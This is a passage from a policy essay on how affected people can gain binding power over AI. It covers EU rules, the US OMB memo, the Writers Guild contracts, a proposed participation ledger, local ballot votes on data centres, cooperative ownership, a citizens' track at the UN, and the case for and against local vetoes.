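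The groups also object to the transition rules. Systems already on the market by December 2027 may be exempt from the full duties unless their makers modify them substantially, and those that public authorities use have until August 2030. A public clinic that bought a high-risk chatbot in early 2027 might therefore have three years before it had to assess anything. Companies that decide a system in a listed area is not high-risk will have to publish less about it. They can also leave out their reasons, which would make the classification harder for patients to dispute.

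Once the duties apply, regulators will have strong powers to enforce them. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and it can investigate after a complaint. It can charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But the office decides whether to pursue a case, and the person who complained cannot compel it to.

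Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to go further by requiring the design process to include an independent person with special training. This person would recommend whom to involve and check whether the developers took their views into account. The law would not set a fixed list of groups to consult, since even two hospitals in one country may work differently. Developers would have to publish the input they received and show what they did with it, and participants could contest the result. This would make it harder for developers to consult people and then ignore what they said. However, Maas and Moreno Inglés leave open who would appoint and pay the independent person, and what would happen if a participant's challenge succeeded.

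In the United States, the main federal rules cover only the government's own use of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which OMB describes as AI that could significantly affect the public. The practices include testing before use, monitoring, human oversight, and consulting end users and the public, but the agency runs the consultation and decides what to do with the answers. Agencies had a year to document their compliance. They can also grant waivers, which they must report and disclose publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

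*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these rules and the Biden administration's earlier version to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Outside pressure therefore produced requirements that outlasted a change of president. But a memorandum is a White House instruction to federal agencies, so a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't help tenants whose landlord is a private company.

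### Union contracts

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to use it and must tell them if any material it gives them came from an AI system.

The contract mainly protects writers' pay and credit. Without it, a studio could have a model write a rough script and then hire a writer to "rewrite" it for a lower fee and a smaller credit. Under the contract, AI output does not count as literary or source material, so the writer receives the same pay and credit as if the AI draft did not exist. This removes one reason to replace a writer's first draft, without anyone having to decide whether AI is good for cinema.

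The Guild's members ratified a renewal in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that the renewal also requires studios to notify the Guild in writing if they license writers' scripts to train generative AI. Notice gives the Guild a chance to object or bargain, but does not in itself let writers refuse. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the union's summary of the deal fairly light on AI, but expected the issue to become more contentious over the contract's four years.

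The terms have survived one round of bargaining. That is a good sign, but judging how well studios have kept to them would require a record of grievances and their outcomes. The contract also binds only the studios, so it doesn't cover an AI company that trains on scripts it found elsewhere.

Writers got these terms because they could stop production. Patients have no comparable threat, since a patient who boycotts the clinic mostly harms herself. The clinic's receptionists might have one, and a contract that guaranteed a staffed phone line would also protect patients who cannot text. But a union bargains for its members, so if the managers offered the receptionists good severance pay instead, the union might reasonably accept it. UTOPIA's printers similarly secured their own position while the typists' jobs remained at risk.

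### A ledger of who changed what

Even an organisation that promises to act on people's advice may lose track of the promise. Staff leave, the software supplier updates the model, and nobody remembers why a particular rule was there. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a Participation Ledger, a database that links each contribution to the changes it led to. At the clinic it might work like this:

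1. A patient reports that the chatbot treated "my chest is tight" as a routine request. The clinic records the report, along with the patient's role, what she agreed to, any payment and any limits on reuse.
2. The developers turn the report into a test, with a set of similar messages and the response each should get.
3. They change the chatbot's instructions and record that the report prompted the change.
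4. They run the test before and after the change, and again whenever the model changes.
5. If a later version fails, a patients' representative whom the clinic has authorised can issue a "Capability Voucher", which pauses automatic booking until the chatbot passes.
6. When the test catches a fault, the patient or her association earns "Participation Credits", which the clinic can convert into payment under terms it has agreed.

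The repeated test is the most useful part because local instructions can stop working when a company replaces the underlying model, and the test would reveal the failure before a patient encountered it. The ledger only allows additions, and digital fingerprints of the entries make later tampering detectable. It can show that the developers credited the report for the change at the time, but not that the report caused it.

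To find out what such a ledger would need, Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban AI projects in Montreal, including some of his own. None fully documented how people's contributions had led to particular changes, and only one stated the terms of payment. The others may have paid people, but an outsider could not tell.

Mushkani has checked that the data format can hold the necessary information, but has not reported any organisation using the ledger. The ledger is also not a legal instrument, so the voucher pauses the chatbot only if the clinic has agreed to this, and it has no effect on the company that makes the model. Mushkani therefore suggests writing the ledger into purchasing contracts, so that suppliers must provide updated records and repeatable tests with every release. His thesis on Montreal similarly treats a city's purchasing as a way to secure audits, remedies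 and fresh approval when a system changes. As a buyer, a city has leverage over suppliers that a residents' group lacks.

Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger has risks. A record of who complained could help someone punish them. People might submit poor contributions to earn credits, and organisations might fill in every field while keeping all the power. A patients' association would do well to settle the right to pause the chatbot before the record-keeping, because recording patients' advice does not help them book appointments if the advice is ignored.

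### Voting on data centres

Some communities have used an older form of binding power, the local ballot, against the data centres that run AI. These warehouses of computers need a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters supported limits in 40 of them.

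| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for certain large developments | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
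| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning of land to allow data centres | 4 | Failed |
| Permission to build on a particular area | 1 | Failed |
| Approval of a village's negotiating terms with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

Harwood was the only place where the side favouring limits lost. Nine of the other 40 measures were non-binding, so those results put pressure on officials but didn't oblige them to act. The rest had direct consequences, as in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters kept data centres off four residential sites by refusing to rezone them.

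The measures were also concentrated in Ohio, which had 21 of them, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Trapnell also cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Places that vote on data centres are probably places where people already object to them, so the 40 results do not show that randomly chosen towns would vote the same way.

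Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and says that Black environmental organisers had fought this battle for years. These complaints are about the local effects of data centres. A town that bans data centres still has no say over how a model behaves, and its residents can go on using models that run elsewhere. Tenants whom a landlord rejects using such a model may live a thousand miles from the data centre and have no vote on either the data centre or the model.

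If many towns refused data centers, they could eventually limit how much computing power companies can build and so gain some influence over AI in general. But voters could only allow or refuse a building, so they could not use their vote to ask for better speech recognition or a fairer screening program.

### Owning the system

Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that rules alone leave developers with their main source of power, ownership of the data, chips and networks that AI depends on. They discuss three alternatives. Under Trebor Scholz's "platform cooperativism", workers and other members would own online platforms, such as those that sell labour by the hour. James Muldoon's "platform socialism" would place digital assets under overlapping local, regional, national and global associations, with each asset held at the lowest level that can manage it. Decentralised autonomous organisations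 would record members' votes and payments on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single party controls.

A community can decide how others use what it owns without having to persuade them. Te Hiku Media can refuse a use of its recordings because it holds them and sets the licence. But a community can own only what it can afford. A tenants' association could own a database of complaints about landlords, or a small program for checking rejection letters, but not a general-purpose model that costs a billion dollars to train.

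Maas and Moreno Inglés recognise that if a community owns only something small, the large developers keep their power. Owning the whole chain of production, from minerals to models, would require much wider political change, and Muldoon has not set out a clear route to it. Muldoon's levels help somewhat, because a region or a country could pay for computing that a town could not. But a member of a national cooperative with millions of members has about as much influence over its decisions as a voter has over a government's.

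Shared ownership also does not guarantee equal control. If a blockchain organisation gives votes in proportion to shares or tokens, its richest members can outvote the rest, so the rules themselves allow elite capture. UbuntuAI, which plans to hand its platform to African artists, would need to decide how they will vote before choosing the software to record the votes.

### A citizens' track in international governance

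People affected by a model used worldwide have no common government to vote for. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give them a place in international talks. It grew out of workshops that the Swiss foreign ministry's Peace and Human Rights Division organised with two nonprofits, the ISWE Foundation and Connected by Data. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) cites a precedent, the citizens' track on climate that campaigners launched at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference.

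The campaign published a white paper on 6 July 2026, as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes three parts of the plan. International bodies would hold public deliberations, communities would hold their own assemblies, and a "docking point" would carry views between the two. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people usually deliberate and then make recommendations. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) also want practitioners to produce good shared materials for these discussions, so that each community does not have to start from nothing.

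Without the docking point, community assemblies would produce reports that nobody in the negotiations had to read. Even with it, the Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot give orders to companies, so an assembly's recommendation would bind them only if governments turned it into law. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* reproduces the white paper's argument to governments that AI policy made without the public will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. Governments may take that warning more seriously after the data-centre votes.

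The campaign is at an early stage. In July it sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September it was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies (Citizens' Track on AI, 2026). Assemblies may get results more easily from an institution that can adopt their rules itself. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?*, for example, reports on six universities that let students help make their AI rules.

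### The case against vetoes

If participation is weak without binding power, the obvious remedy is to let affected people say no, though there are good reasons to be careful with this option. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control includes it, and Suresh and colleagues would give it to patients and staff at each hospital.

A local veto can block something that benefits many more people elsewhere. Suppose a data centre would cost each of 5,000 residents $200 a year in noise and higher bills, and would be worth $1 a year to each of 3 million users elsewhere. The residents would have good reason to vote against it, although the users' total gain of $3 million a year would be three times the residents' loss of $1 million.

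This is a reason to bargain more than a reason to reject the veto. The developer could pay each resident $300, for $1.5 million in all, and still leave a surplus. Without a veto, it would not have to pay them anything. Two of the November measures move toward such a bargain. Perry, Ohio, now requires financial guarantees from large developers that want certain tax breaks, and Grove City, also in Ohio, attached enforceable standards on community impact to its requirement for voter approval. But a bargain can fail if the developer cannot collect enough from its users to pay for it, or if some residents will not accept any sum for the loss of a quiet street.

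A refused project may also move to a community that is less able to refuse. Trapnell lists jobs, investment and property tax revenue among the benefits that data centres can bring, and these are most tempting where money is short. If a wealthy town with good lawyers votes no, the developer may build near people who have neither, and the veto will have moved the noise without reducing it. The November votes are too recent to show whether this is happening. Marginalised communities may not always give in, though. According to Mahoney, Black organisers had been resisting such projects long before most of these towns voted.

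Rules for a whole state or country would prevent developers from playing towns against one another. But each town's residents would be a small minority of the voters. A state's voters could decide to put every data centre in one rural county, whose residents would lose even if they all voted against it.

Finally, a veto favours people who are organised enough to use it. An open ballot reduces this problem, though people with strong feelings are still more likely to vote. The problem is worse when a few representatives hold the power, as with the ledger's vouchers. Suppose an active group of older patients got the right to block the clinic's chatbot and used it. Deaf patients, who had waited years for a way to book without a phone call, would lose the chatbot without having had a say. Himmelreich's worry that a majority may be content with an injustice to a minority applies just as much to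 a small group with a veto.

These objections are weaker against more limited forms of refusal. If each patient has the right to deal with a person instead of the chatbot, people who cannot text are protected and deaf patients can keep using the chatbot. The clinic has to pay for both, which may be fair when it replaces a service that some patients depend on. Individual refusal does not work for a data centre, because neighbours cannot opt out of its noise. It would not protect most rejected tenants either, unless the law also stopped landlords from turning away anyone who refused.

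When a decision has to be made collectively, communities can have the power to delay it. The three moratoriums that passed in Maine each run for six months, and a ledger voucher would pause a function only until it passed its test. If the clinic's patients could postpone closing the phone line for six months, the managers would have to use that time to improve the chatbot, find the money for a receptionist, or explain in public why they were going ahead anyway.
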